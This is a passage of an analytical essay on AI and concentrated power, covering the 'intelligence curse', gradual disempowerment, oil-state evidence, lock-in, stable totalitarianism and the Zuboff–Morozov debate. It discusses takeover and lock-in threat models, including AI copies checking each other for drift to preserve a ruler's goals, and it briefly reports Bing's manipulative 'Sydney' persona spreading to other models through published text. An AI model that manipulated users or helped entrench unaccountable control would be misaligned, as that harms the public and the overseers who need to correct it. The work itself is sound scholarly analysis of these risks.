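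Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one that affects oil states. Oil can run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still staffs its army and ministries with people. Drago and Laine suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, that share was 11.5 percent in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They would take a rise in the corporate share toward these levels as a sign that governments were coming to depend on AI as oil states depend on oil.

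### What repression costs a government

Suppose a government gets 80 of its 100 in revenue from people's work and 20 from AI companies. If it banned unions, closed newspapers and jailed its critics, people would produce half as much and the government would lose 40. If only 10 came from work and 90 from AI companies, the same repression would cost it 5. Rulers who thought silencing the opposition was worth 15 would hold back in the first case and go ahead in the second, even if they were no crueler.

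The same arithmetic applies to helping people. A training program that costs 5 and raises workers' output by 10 percent pays for itself when work supplies 80, because it brings in 8, but it brings in only 1 when work supplies 10.

The example depends on labor's contribution falling in absolute terms, not only as a share of revenue. If AI raised total revenue to 1,000 while work still supplied 80, repression would still cost 40, though the loss might matter little to a government that rich. The example also assumes that AI companies would keep paying 90 whatever happened to the population. That is plausible if they sell mainly to foreign governments or to each other, but not if they sell to the people the government is repressing. Finally, it assumes that rulers care only about revenue, when most also have to think about elections, courts and their own soldiers.

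### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence that could happen without any ruler choosing repression. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interests. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because an institution that depends on people has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended protection may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

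In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Competition would push companies to give AI first the work and then the decisions, such as which supplier to use or where to invest, because a company that had a person check every decision would be slower than its rivals. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to acquire, which would make them easier to replace.

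During this process, people might live well for a long time on dividends or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and materials. A farmer might sell a field to a datacenter operator that could pay more for it than people could pay for the food grown there.

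The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and increasingly communicated with each other, they could keep passing on an idea even if it ruined every person who adopted it.

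Kulveit and colleagues offer a mild example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, those texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now lead other companies' models to adopt the same persona. A pattern can therefore pass from one model to another through published text. However, Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could do without people.

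Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and police, and as officials who apply the law with some discretion. AI could weaken all of this dependence without a coup. Elections might continue while ministers asked AI systems which laws to propose, how to draft them and what existing law meant. If laws became too complicated for people to understand without AI, voters would find it hard to know what they were voting for.

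Institutions might correct each other. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens who once supplied its revenue would now live on its payments, so the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. People without wages would still be better off with the payments, but the argument suggests that people should secure a legal right to the money while the state still depends on them.

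### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest available test of these arguments, and their records differ widely. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept control of the oil money, fell only from 263 to 109.

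Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the threat has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might prevent another threat from arising.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies had mistaken other lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarian rule. Many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

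In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect of oil had changed over time. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalized the industry or demanded better terms, and their share of the profits rose, by one estimate, from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate as countries without it. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

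This timing supports the intelligence curse argument, because oil began to hold back democracy only after the money reached governments. But the measured effect was modest. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. The drop was 4.7 points when Andersen and Ross dated the change to 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures understate the effect in autocracies, because in other studies oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies.

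Ross (2015) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. Smith and Waldner (2021) disagree. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they argue researchers have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.

Oil's effect on autocracy is harder to measure because oil may have influenced which countries exist. If oil helped some small monarchies become independent while larger neighbors absorbed those without it, researchers would find plenty of oil-rich monarchies but few oil-poor ones to compare them with. Oil would then appear to keep monarchs in power. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* reports a bias of this general kind on the Arabian Peninsula and finds that correcting for it makes oil's effect on the survival of autocracies negligible.

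Democracies have also coped with oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that Guyana's huge oil discovery hasn't transformed its politics as the theory suggests. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept the Norwegian case. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* as evidence that countries with fairly high levels of democracy avoided the harm that oil did elsewhere. But Drago and Laine worry that few countries are governed as well as Norway.

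Norway is also a less demanding test than it seems. It gets about 70 percent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. In the revenue example, it is much closer to the government that gets 80 from people's work than to the one that gets 10. The oil studies therefore give some support to the claim that outside income helps autocrats stay in power, but very little to the claim that it turns democracies into autocracies. They can't show what a government would do if it didn't need people even as soldiers and officials, because no oil state has been in that position.

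### Customers, shareholders and voters

Even if companies didn't need workers, they might still need people to buy their products. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's distinction between two stages of automation. In the first, labor's share of income falls sharply but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems both produce and consume, though Irwin and colleagues say this happens only in the most extreme forecasts. For the first stage, they propose that each government tax the use of AI by consumers in its jurisdiction, which could replace some of its lost revenue from wages.

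Being customers protects people less than it might seem. Suppose a government takes 100 in tax from AI companies and gives it to people without jobs, who spend it all on those companies' products. If the products cost 60 to make, the companies end up 60 worse off than with no tax and no sales, because they have only got their own money back and have given away the goods. Customers are valuable to a seller when their money comes from somewhere else, which for most people means wages. Drago and Laine expect AI owners to sell to each other instead, trading land, energy and computing power to use in whatever projects they choose, such as settling Mars.

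Shares could give people an income that doesn't depend on wages. If Norway's fund earned 3 percent a year after inflation, it could pay every Norwegian $9,000 a year indefinitely. Wide ownership of AI companies would prevent much of the economic harm that Drago and Laine predict, since people would gain directly as the companies grew. But many people own few shares or none, and shareholders rely on courts and governments to enforce their rights.

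Votes are a better protection because they don't depend on earning anything. Retired people produce little that governments can tax, yet democracies spend heavily on them. This is a serious problem for any theory in which governments care for people only when they gain from it. Drago and Laine could reply that retired people live alongside workers who expect to retire, and that no democracy has yet had a whole population in the position of retirees. But they also think democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse, and they grant that economic incentives don't completely determine what societies do.

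### Work that might remain

Some work may stay human because customers prefer human workers. Many parents would want a human teacher even if a machine taught better. Drago and Laine answer that this preference won't keep teachers employed if parents have no wages and the government has no reason to fund schools.

AI owners would presumably want human teachers, nurses and musicians too, and they could pay for them. Suppose owners make up 1 percent of the population and each employs ten people. Then 10 percent would work for the owners, and 89 percent would have neither shares nor a job. Those employees would create more jobs by spending their wages on other people's services, but all the jobs would depend on what the owners chose to spend.

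Rising wages wouldn't show that workers will keep their bargaining power either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything. In such an economy, workers could be doing better than ever a few years before losing most of that power.

### How far replacement has gone

So far, there is little sign of the general replacement of workers that these arguments describe. Irwin and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for mass unemployment, write that the "jury is still out" on whether AI will cause it. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American output has stayed close to 60 percent for over a century.

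The clearest change is among young workers. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, which found that in jobs exposed to AI, employment fell for early-career workers but not for experienced ones. Other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring by technology companies, could explain part of the difference. If AI is the main cause, the effects may extend beyond young workers, because a company that hires no junior programmers this year will have fewer experienced ones to promote in ten years.

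### Whether people would resist

People who still have jobs and votes could use them to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating society as a passive victim of technology. He points out that almost every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, while real societies also react against changes that hurt them. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society that is caused by people expecting advanced AI and may come before the technology does.

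His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. He also thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, because he expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, and China's ruling party keeps a tight hold on its economy.

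Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before any revolt began. He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to use the state against AI companies and explain how these might backfire. But they say little about who would resist or when, and their prediction of a permanent loss of influence depends on both.

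His examples suggest that the timing of resistance matters a great deal. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Power also depends on who can get weapons. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how a small elite of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield when good weapons required bronze, which was scarce. Power became less concentrated once iron let armies equip much of the population. Armies of drones could return the advantage to a few owners. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers still need workers and armies still need recruits, although the danger is hardest to see during that period.

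### Companies that still need users

Today's AI companies need people in several ways. They can use customers' conversations to improve their models, they earn money from subscriptions, and they need voters to tolerate them. One company could easily fit both theories by collecting behavioral surplus from the people who use its products and selling businesses the systems that replace those people at work.

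Those two interests can conflict, and the sums involved are very unequal. Suppose an insurance company uses AI to replace 10,000 clerks who each cost it $50,000 a year. It saves $500 million a year, and the AI company charges it a fifth of that, or $100 million. If every clerk then cancels a $20 monthly subscription to the AI company's assistant, the AI company loses only $2.4 million a year. It also loses some of the clerks' data and advertising revenue, but these would have to be worth almost $10,000 per clerk each year to outweigh the fee. The need for users therefore gives an AI company little reason to protect anyone's job. If thousands of businesses made the same choice, they would eventually damage the market they all sell to, but no single business would bear much of that loss.

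The need for data could also weaken. The notes to *The Intelligence Curse* point out that AI systems can learn from large datasets and also from simulated tasks that reward success. A company that relied mainly on these tasks would have less use for customers' conversations, though it might still need those conversations to find out what customers want.

Companies may need public tolerance for longer than they need data or subscribers, because governments can refuse permits for datacenters, raise taxes or ban a product. But a company doesn't need everyone's support. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the industry, such as those who work for it, supply it or build its infrastructure. In a democracy, this bloc would have to win elections or persuade those who do. An autocrat who controlled the AI could rely on a much smaller bloc.

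## Irreversibility and lock-in

People who lose their leverage over a government or a company may later win it back. The AI safety researchers fear an irreversible loss, which they call "lock-in". The word also describes much smaller problems, so this section separates four things that are hard to undo.

Customer lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a service, such as the time the woman with the AI assistant would need to set up a new one. A law requiring companies to export an assistant's memories in a usable form would remove most of that difficulty.

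Political entrenchment happens when people in office change the rules so that voters find it harder to remove them. A governing party might redraw districts until the opposition needs 55 percent of the vote to win half the seats. The opposition can still win, though it may take a very long time. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors held the presidency for 71 years before losing the 2000 election.

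AI researchers use "lock-in" to mean that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. A permanent worldwide ban on slavery would count, so lock-in need not be bad. But people who lock in their values also lock in their mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the Romans' moral blind spots had become permanent policy.

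Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and permanent dystopias, whether a small group enforces them on everyone else or nobody wanted them. The second kind of dystopia is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A locked-in regime is an existential catastrophe only if it prevents most of what humanity could otherwise have achieved. A dictatorship that held one small country forever would be terrible for its people but would not meet this definition.

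### What Zuboff thinks people can undo

Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism is "not inevitable". She considers it an economic creation, not a property of digital technology, so democracies can revise, supervise, and perhaps outlaw it. Her precedent is the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth-century United States, when the law barely restrained large industrial companies. Americans then used their position as workers and customers to win new laws and regulators.

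Zuboff uses much darker language elsewhere in the same article, saying that users have no exit and are "dancing in their chains". She also compares the damage to climate change, arguing that just as industrial civilization flourished at the expense of nature, an information civilization built on surveillance will thrive at the expense of human nature. She mainly means people's capacity to decide for themselves and make moral judgments, which she thinks democracy requires.

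The climate comparison suggests how a law could end surveillance capitalism without undoing its damage. A legislature can close every coal plant, but the carbon dioxide already in the air will affect the climate for centuries. Similarly, a ban on selling predictions could take effect next year and still leave a population less able to govern itself. If that damage goes far enough, Zuboff's optimism is harder to justify, because the same population would have to demand the ban.

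There is little sign that people's acceptance of surveillance has become irreversible. After years of targeted advertising, most iPhone users reportedly refused tracking once Apple made it easy. Zuboff describes a "psychic numbing", in which people become resigned or tell themselves that they have nothing to hide. Resignation can lift quickly when people see a realistic alternative, but tapping a button on a phone is much easier than years of political organizing. Zuboff notes that in 1833 British aristocrats still lumped manufacturers, laborers and paupers together as "the lower classes", and that it took decades for a working class with its own interests to emerge. She thinks users are at a similarly early stage.

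Zuboff therefore describes a system that is hard to end and may become harder to end with delay, but that ordinary politics can still defeat. Unlike the AI researchers who write about lock-in, she doesn't make claims about it lasting on the scale of a thousand years.

### A yearly chance of ending

Suppose for simplicity that a regime has the same chance, *h*, of ending in any given year. The chance that it survives for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and its expected duration is 1/*h* years.

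| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 2 in a billion | 50 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

A few well-known regimes give a rough idea of how often dictatorships have ended. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for about 4, and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years so far. Three of these regimes ended in a combined 168 years of rule, which gives a yearly chance of ending of about 1.8 percent. Four regimes picked for their notoriety are a poor sample, but any reasonable sample of dictatorships would give a figure far above 0.01 percent.

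The catastrophic claim is about *h*, so its proponents have to show that AI could make a future dictator's regime at least a hundred times less likely to end in any given year. They don't have to show that the dictator would be crueler than Stalin. A claim of permanent rule requires a much lower *h*. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, *h* would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, more than 25,000 times lower than the rate for those four regimes.

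Nobody could confirm such a low figure by watching a new regime for a few years, so the evidence has to come mainly from how the regime works. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that *h* is 2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent. If the regime survives for a decade, the observer should raise the chance of the lower figure only from 10 to 12 percent. After a century, it would still be 45 percent.

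### How AI could make a regime last

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by Stephen Clare, considers the risk that a totalitarian regime could last for many millennia or forever. Such a regime forces its whole population into complete subservience to the state. Clare thinks past totalitarian regimes fell through some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home, and trouble after a leader's death or departure. AI could weaken all three of these threats to a regime.

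If AI did both the work and the fighting, people would have no labor to withhold, no force that could match the government's, and no soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. Surveillance and better lie detection could also expose a conspiracy before it had more than a few members.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), is especially interested in succession. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he observed that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Rulers have tried to avoid the problem by prolonging their lives. Clare repeats several examples from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*: Chinese emperors tried immortality elixirs, some of which probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung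 received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of public money on life extension research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

With advanced AI, a ruler could die and leave behind a system that kept carrying out his instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that extremely long-lasting institutions of this kind would be technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do.

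The argument for lock-in starts with the reliability of digital storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same text and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point in the text each year, and the errors are independent, the chance that two or more copies have an error there in the same year is about 3 in a trillion. Adding more copies lowers that chance further. A ruler's goals could therefore survive for as long as somebody maintained the machines.

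Preserving a text perfectly is useless if nobody follows it, and human officials die and leave successors who reinterpret old rules or stop believing in them. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that AI systems could understand complicated goals and apply them to new situations, while other copies checked them for drift and replaced any that had changed. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be feasible, not that it will happen.

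Their condition about the world's powers matters because foreign rivals threaten any regime. Caplan adds that rivals restrain a government even in peacetime, because it has to treat its citizens well enough to keep people and capital from leaving, and because everyone can see which country's policies work better. A single world government would face neither pressure. Clare thinks a dominant regime could also monitor other groups' technology and attack any group that started to catch up.

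These protections would make a regime permanent only if together they made every cause of collapse extremely unlikely, including causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, with 0.7 points coming from foreign rivals, 0.7 from resistance at home and 0.6 from succession. If AI removed the first two risks entirely, the regime's expected lifespan would still be only about 170 years.

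### Why a regime might still end

Rulers have been wrong about their own permanence. In a diary entry dated May 8, 1943, which Clare quotes, Joseph Goebbels recorded Hitler's "unshakable conviction" that Germany would master all of Europe, after which world domination was "practically certain". Germany's surrender took effect exactly two years later. In the mid-1980s, about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments, and within a few years most of those in Europe had fallen. These cases are a good reason to distrust claims that a regime is invincible, but they are weaker evidence against the argument about AI, because all these governments depended on human soldiers, officials and heirs.

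The technical argument also has a gap, because preserving the words of an order does not necessarily preserve their meaning. A ruler might order an AI system to protect "the nation" forever. Three centuries later, migration and marriage could have mixed its people with those of its neighbors. Even a perfect copy of the order would not specify who now belonged to the nation. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that very advanced technology might preserve simulations of the founders' minds to answer such questions. The simulated founders could still disagree, and they would be judging a world they had never known.

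Many copies also help only if they fail independently. If a mistake in training gave every copy the same flaw, they would all agree on the wrong answer. But such a failure wouldn't necessarily free anyone, because a system that had drifted from the ruler's goals might keep control of the army and use it for something else. The ruler's plan would then fail, but everyone else would be just as powerless.

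Ruling groups can split as well. Five people who share control of an AI army form ten pairs. If each pair has a 0.1 percent chance of a violent quarrel each year, the group has about a 1 percent chance of one each year and can expect to hold together for about a century. A dictator who ruled alone would avoid this problem but would have to find another way to handle succession. In the past, splits at the top often helped ordinary people because the factions needed supporters. If a faction needed only machines, the quarrel might just leave four rulers instead of five. The value of *h* therefore depends on whether it measures the end of a particular ruling group or the end of concentrated power itself.

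World domination would be difficult to achieve. According to Clare, the British Empire at its peak contained about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols controlled about 20 percent of the land and 30 percent of the people. He thinks a large lead in AI could let one country go further, perhaps through threats alone. But other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and would have their own AI systems and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. A regime that stopped at its own borders might still last a long time, and Clare counts permanently losing one large country to such a regime as losing a substantial part of humanity's future.

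### Putting numbers on it

For the next century or so, Clare gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries to use it that way, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 0.3 percent. He says he is very unsure of all three guesses. Doubling each would raise the result to 2.5 percent, and halving each would lower it to 0.04 percent.

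The researcher David Althaus thinks the risk is higher. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he quotes Clare's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a ninetieth of the 1 in 330 that the profile now gives. Althaus was writing about a broader danger, that a totalitarian regime might control a significant part of humanity's future without controlling all of it. He suggests that he and Clare may disagree about how far other countries' reasons to resist would protect against this. A shared interest in resisting may not be enough, since each country could wait for the others to take on the burden.

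Caplan gives a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't shrink, and rises to 25 percent if it shrinks to one. These figures are consistent only if he thinks the chance of the world ending up with a single government is at most 20 percent. He wrote before the current arguments about AI, and the technology he discusses in his estimates is genetic screening for personality, which a government might use to breed obedient citizens.

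These estimates cover different periods and different outcomes, so averaging them would make little sense. Caplan's are useful mainly because they show how important he thinks the survival of independent countries is. His estimate is 250 times as high if only one country remains as it is if the number of countries doesn't fall. By this reasoning, keeping several independent centers of power protects people even if some are unpleasant.

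### How much a small chance should count

The case for giving permanence great weight rests on expected value. A 20 percent chance of an oppressive government that lasts 50 years amounts to 10 expected years of oppression, while a 0.3 percent chance of one that lasts a million years amounts to 3,000. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, largely because so many people may live in it. A longtermist who trusted these numbers would consider the less likely danger far more important.

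Critics object that the same method can justify almost anything. Suppose a regime that would last a trillion years has a one-in-a-billion chance of arising. Its expected duration is 1,000 years, so this danger outweighs the 20 percent chance of 50 bad years, even though it almost certainly won't happen. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations even when the probabilities are tiny "fanaticism", and some defend it.

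The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in *High Risk, Low Reward*. People who worry about existential risk often think humanity faces many serious dangers, but preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. If other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity can expect to survive only about 1,000 more years even in a free world. A permanent dictatorship could then deprive people of about 1,000 good years on average. A 0.3 percent chance of such a dictatorship is an expected loss of 3 years, less than the 10 years at stake in the ordinary case. Longtermists can reply that the dangers may fall sharply after the present period, or that life under the dictatorship could be worse than no life at all. Either reply could restore the larger number, but each adds an assumption that is hard to check.

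It is also uncertain how bad a permanent regime would be. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a completely secure ruler would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. If AI had also made the world very rich, people might live comfortably. But they would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill and have no remedy if the ruler or a successor turned cruel.

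Caplan admits that his numbers are guesses, but he doesn't think this is a reason to take totalitarianism less seriously than asteroids, whose risk scientists can estimate much better. He also warns that fear of catastrophe can make totalitarianism more likely. In a 2008 Econlib post, he argued that people who want a world government to deal with global risks could help bring about something worse. Clare thinks this is a real danger, but that the world may still need stronger international institutions to manage technologies such as AI.

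A small chance of permanent rule is a good reason to adopt protections that would be useful anyway, such as preventing any one person from commanding an army of machines. It is a much weaker reason to accept severe and nearly certain harms, such as constant surveillance of everyone, especially when a future dictator could take over the system.

### Reversible harms that add up

Permanent damage may build up gradually, without a dictator or a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and security failures. These harms interact and make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes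 an irreversible collapse.

Harms that people could reverse one at a time can become irreversible when they happen together, because institutions rely on each other to correct their failures. A court can order the release of an imprisoned journalist, and a newspaper can expose a corrupt judge. If the courts and the press have both failed, neither can correct the other.

Suppose a country relies on five such institutions, and each fails one year in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose the institutions depend on each other, so that the first still fails one year in ten but each failure gives the next institution a 50 percent chance of failing too. All five then fail together about once in 160 years. The combined risk can therefore be serious even if no single problem is catastrophic.

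Kasirzadeh's account gives the AI safety researchers a reason to care about the harms that Zuboff and the other critics describe, since surveillance and manipulation could weaken the institutions that would have to stop a power grab. It also makes better sense of Zuboff's language, because each law that favors data companies can be repealed, but repeal becomes harder if those companies have weakened the press, the legislature and people's confidence in their own judgment.

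The account is hard to test because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and almost any social problem could count as a step toward it. Societies also repair themselves, as Jedlička argues in response to the gradual disempowerment thesis. Even a complete collapse may not be permanent. Germany and Japan lost nearly all their democratic institutions before 1945, and both became stable democracies within a few decades. But they did so under foreign occupation, so their recovery depended on countries whose own institutions had survived. If AI weakened institutions everywhere at once, there might be no such country left.

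## Whether the danger lies in the business model or in the capability

A legislature can ban a business model, but engineers would still know how to build the systems behind it. How much a ban would achieve depends on whether the danger comes from how companies make money or from what their systems can do.

Zuboff blames the business model. "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet," she writes. Surveillance capitalism needs sensors, algorithms and platforms, but she argues that the pursuit of profit from predictions determines what companies build and how they use it. The same thermostat could serve only the household or could also send data about it to a company. On her account, most of the danger would disappear if the technology stayed the same but its owners could no longer profit from predicting and steering people.

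The AI safety researchers think most of the danger would remain under a different business model. A system that could do the work of a million officials, or break into almost any computer network, would be dangerous whether it belonged to a company, a charity or a state. Few of them would say that the owner makes no difference, but they argue that the system's capability determines how much harm an owner could do, and that the owner's source of income has little effect on this.

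### Three thought experiments

Zuboff's argument implies that if every country banned all sales of predictions about people but left the technology alone, companies would lose their main reason to collect more data than their services need, and the pressure to steer people would fade. If the safety researchers are right, the same ban would give people some privacy, but the owner of an AI workforce could still do without human workers.

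The writer Evgeny Morozov doubts that a ban would achieve much even against Google. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, he claims that Zuboff would be content if Google gave up advertising and charged for search. This is unfair to Zuboff, who also objects to companies deciding in secret what to record. But he is right that Google would keep its index of the web and that people would still depend on it.

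Suppose a medical charity or an interior ministry owned the best AI system in the world and sold nothing. If Zuboff's thesis is right, people would be much safer, because nobody would profit from changing their behavior. If the capability thesis is right, they would be in about as much danger as before, and perhaps more with the ministry, which already commands the police. The capability thesis seems closer to the truth, because the charity's director could still run a million copies of a system that obeyed nobody else. People's safety would depend largely on whether a board could dismiss the director or a court could stop the ministry, which neither thesis covers in much detail.

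The charity might also struggle to remain a charity. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but four years later it created a company that could take investors' money, because it needed far more computing power than donations could buy. This gives Zuboff's side some support, since the need for capital can push an owner with other aims into the market. But in this case OpenAI adopted the business model in response to the cost of the capability.

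Suppose advertising companies kept their business model but were limited to the AI systems of 2019. Those systems could rank posts, predict clicks and transcribe speech, but they couldn't run an office. Zuboff was writing about companies with systems like these, so if her thesis is right, most of what she feared would continue, with sensors in more homes and more attempts to influence the people living there. If the capability thesis is right, companies would still need workers, and nobody could stage a coup with machines in place of soldiers.

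Both predictions about the frozen technology are plausible, which suggests that the two theses mostly explain different dangers. The business model explains why a company would want to record what a family says in its kitchen, while capability explains why a ruler might stop needing an army of people. The theses offer competing explanations only for dangers that involve both the business model and capability, such as an assistant that knows someone well and can argue better than anyone they know.

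### Morozov's objection

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review of Zuboff's book, Morozov (2019) says she has misidentified what drives technology companies. He accepts that these companies have gained immense social power, and he thinks she shows well that companies that depend on advertising have a reason to extract ever more data. But she also claims that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with its own imperatives that override the older ones. Morozov thinks she asserts this without proving it, and that where proof is missing she relies on the circular argument that surveillance capitalists extract data because surveillance capitalism requires them to.

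Morozov's simpler theory is that technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profits. They pursue them by growing faster than their competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence, and they collect data when it helps. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year when investors such as SoftBank backed it. Morozov finds it implausible that they invested for the data, and thinks they expected profits once Uber had beaten its rivals.

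His theory also allows for a company dropping surveillance when something else is more profitable. In 2019 he readily accepted that the main digital business might move from personalized advertising to cloud computing or AI. The growth of AI companies that sell subscriptions fits this well.

Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* agrees with him that critics overemphasize surveillance. It points out that by 1991 the credit bureau Equifax had compiled the purchase habits and other details of 120 million Americans into a marketing database to sell on CD-ROM. Google therefore didn't invent the business of collecting behavioral data for advertisers, though it made it much larger and faster.

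Morozov's theory also has a weakness, because the pursuit of profit can explain almost anything a company does. It would have explained Google equally well if Google had charged for search from the start. Zuboff's theory is more specific. It explains why a company that sells predictions would want data from cars, door locks and fitness trackers, and it could turn out to be wrong if such companies stopped wanting that data.

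Morozov makes a more damaging criticism, that other people's web pages, which Google takes for free, explain its profits better than its users' data does. He compares Google with Spotify, which spent $10 billion on music licenses between 2006 and 2018 and lost $810 million in 2020. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion in 2020, and Google didn't pay the websites it indexed the way Spotify pays for music. Zuboff mentions these web pages only in passing, since no user loses anything when Google copies them.

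AI developers also build their products from other people's writing. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains why this could concentrate power. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price toward zero. If a newspaper spends $100,000 on an investigation and an AI system then answers readers' questions about the findings, the AI company can earn money from information the newspaper paid for.

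As AI gets better at extracting value from information, more of that value goes to whoever has the capital to process it on a large scale. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which very few owners, or even one, would hold most of the world's money and information. In their account, the owners of the largest systems gain power whether they sell advertising, subscriptions or new medicines. Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and users to bargain with AI companies as groups.

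### Whittaker on where AI came from

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, thinks the business model produced the capability. Her paper *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

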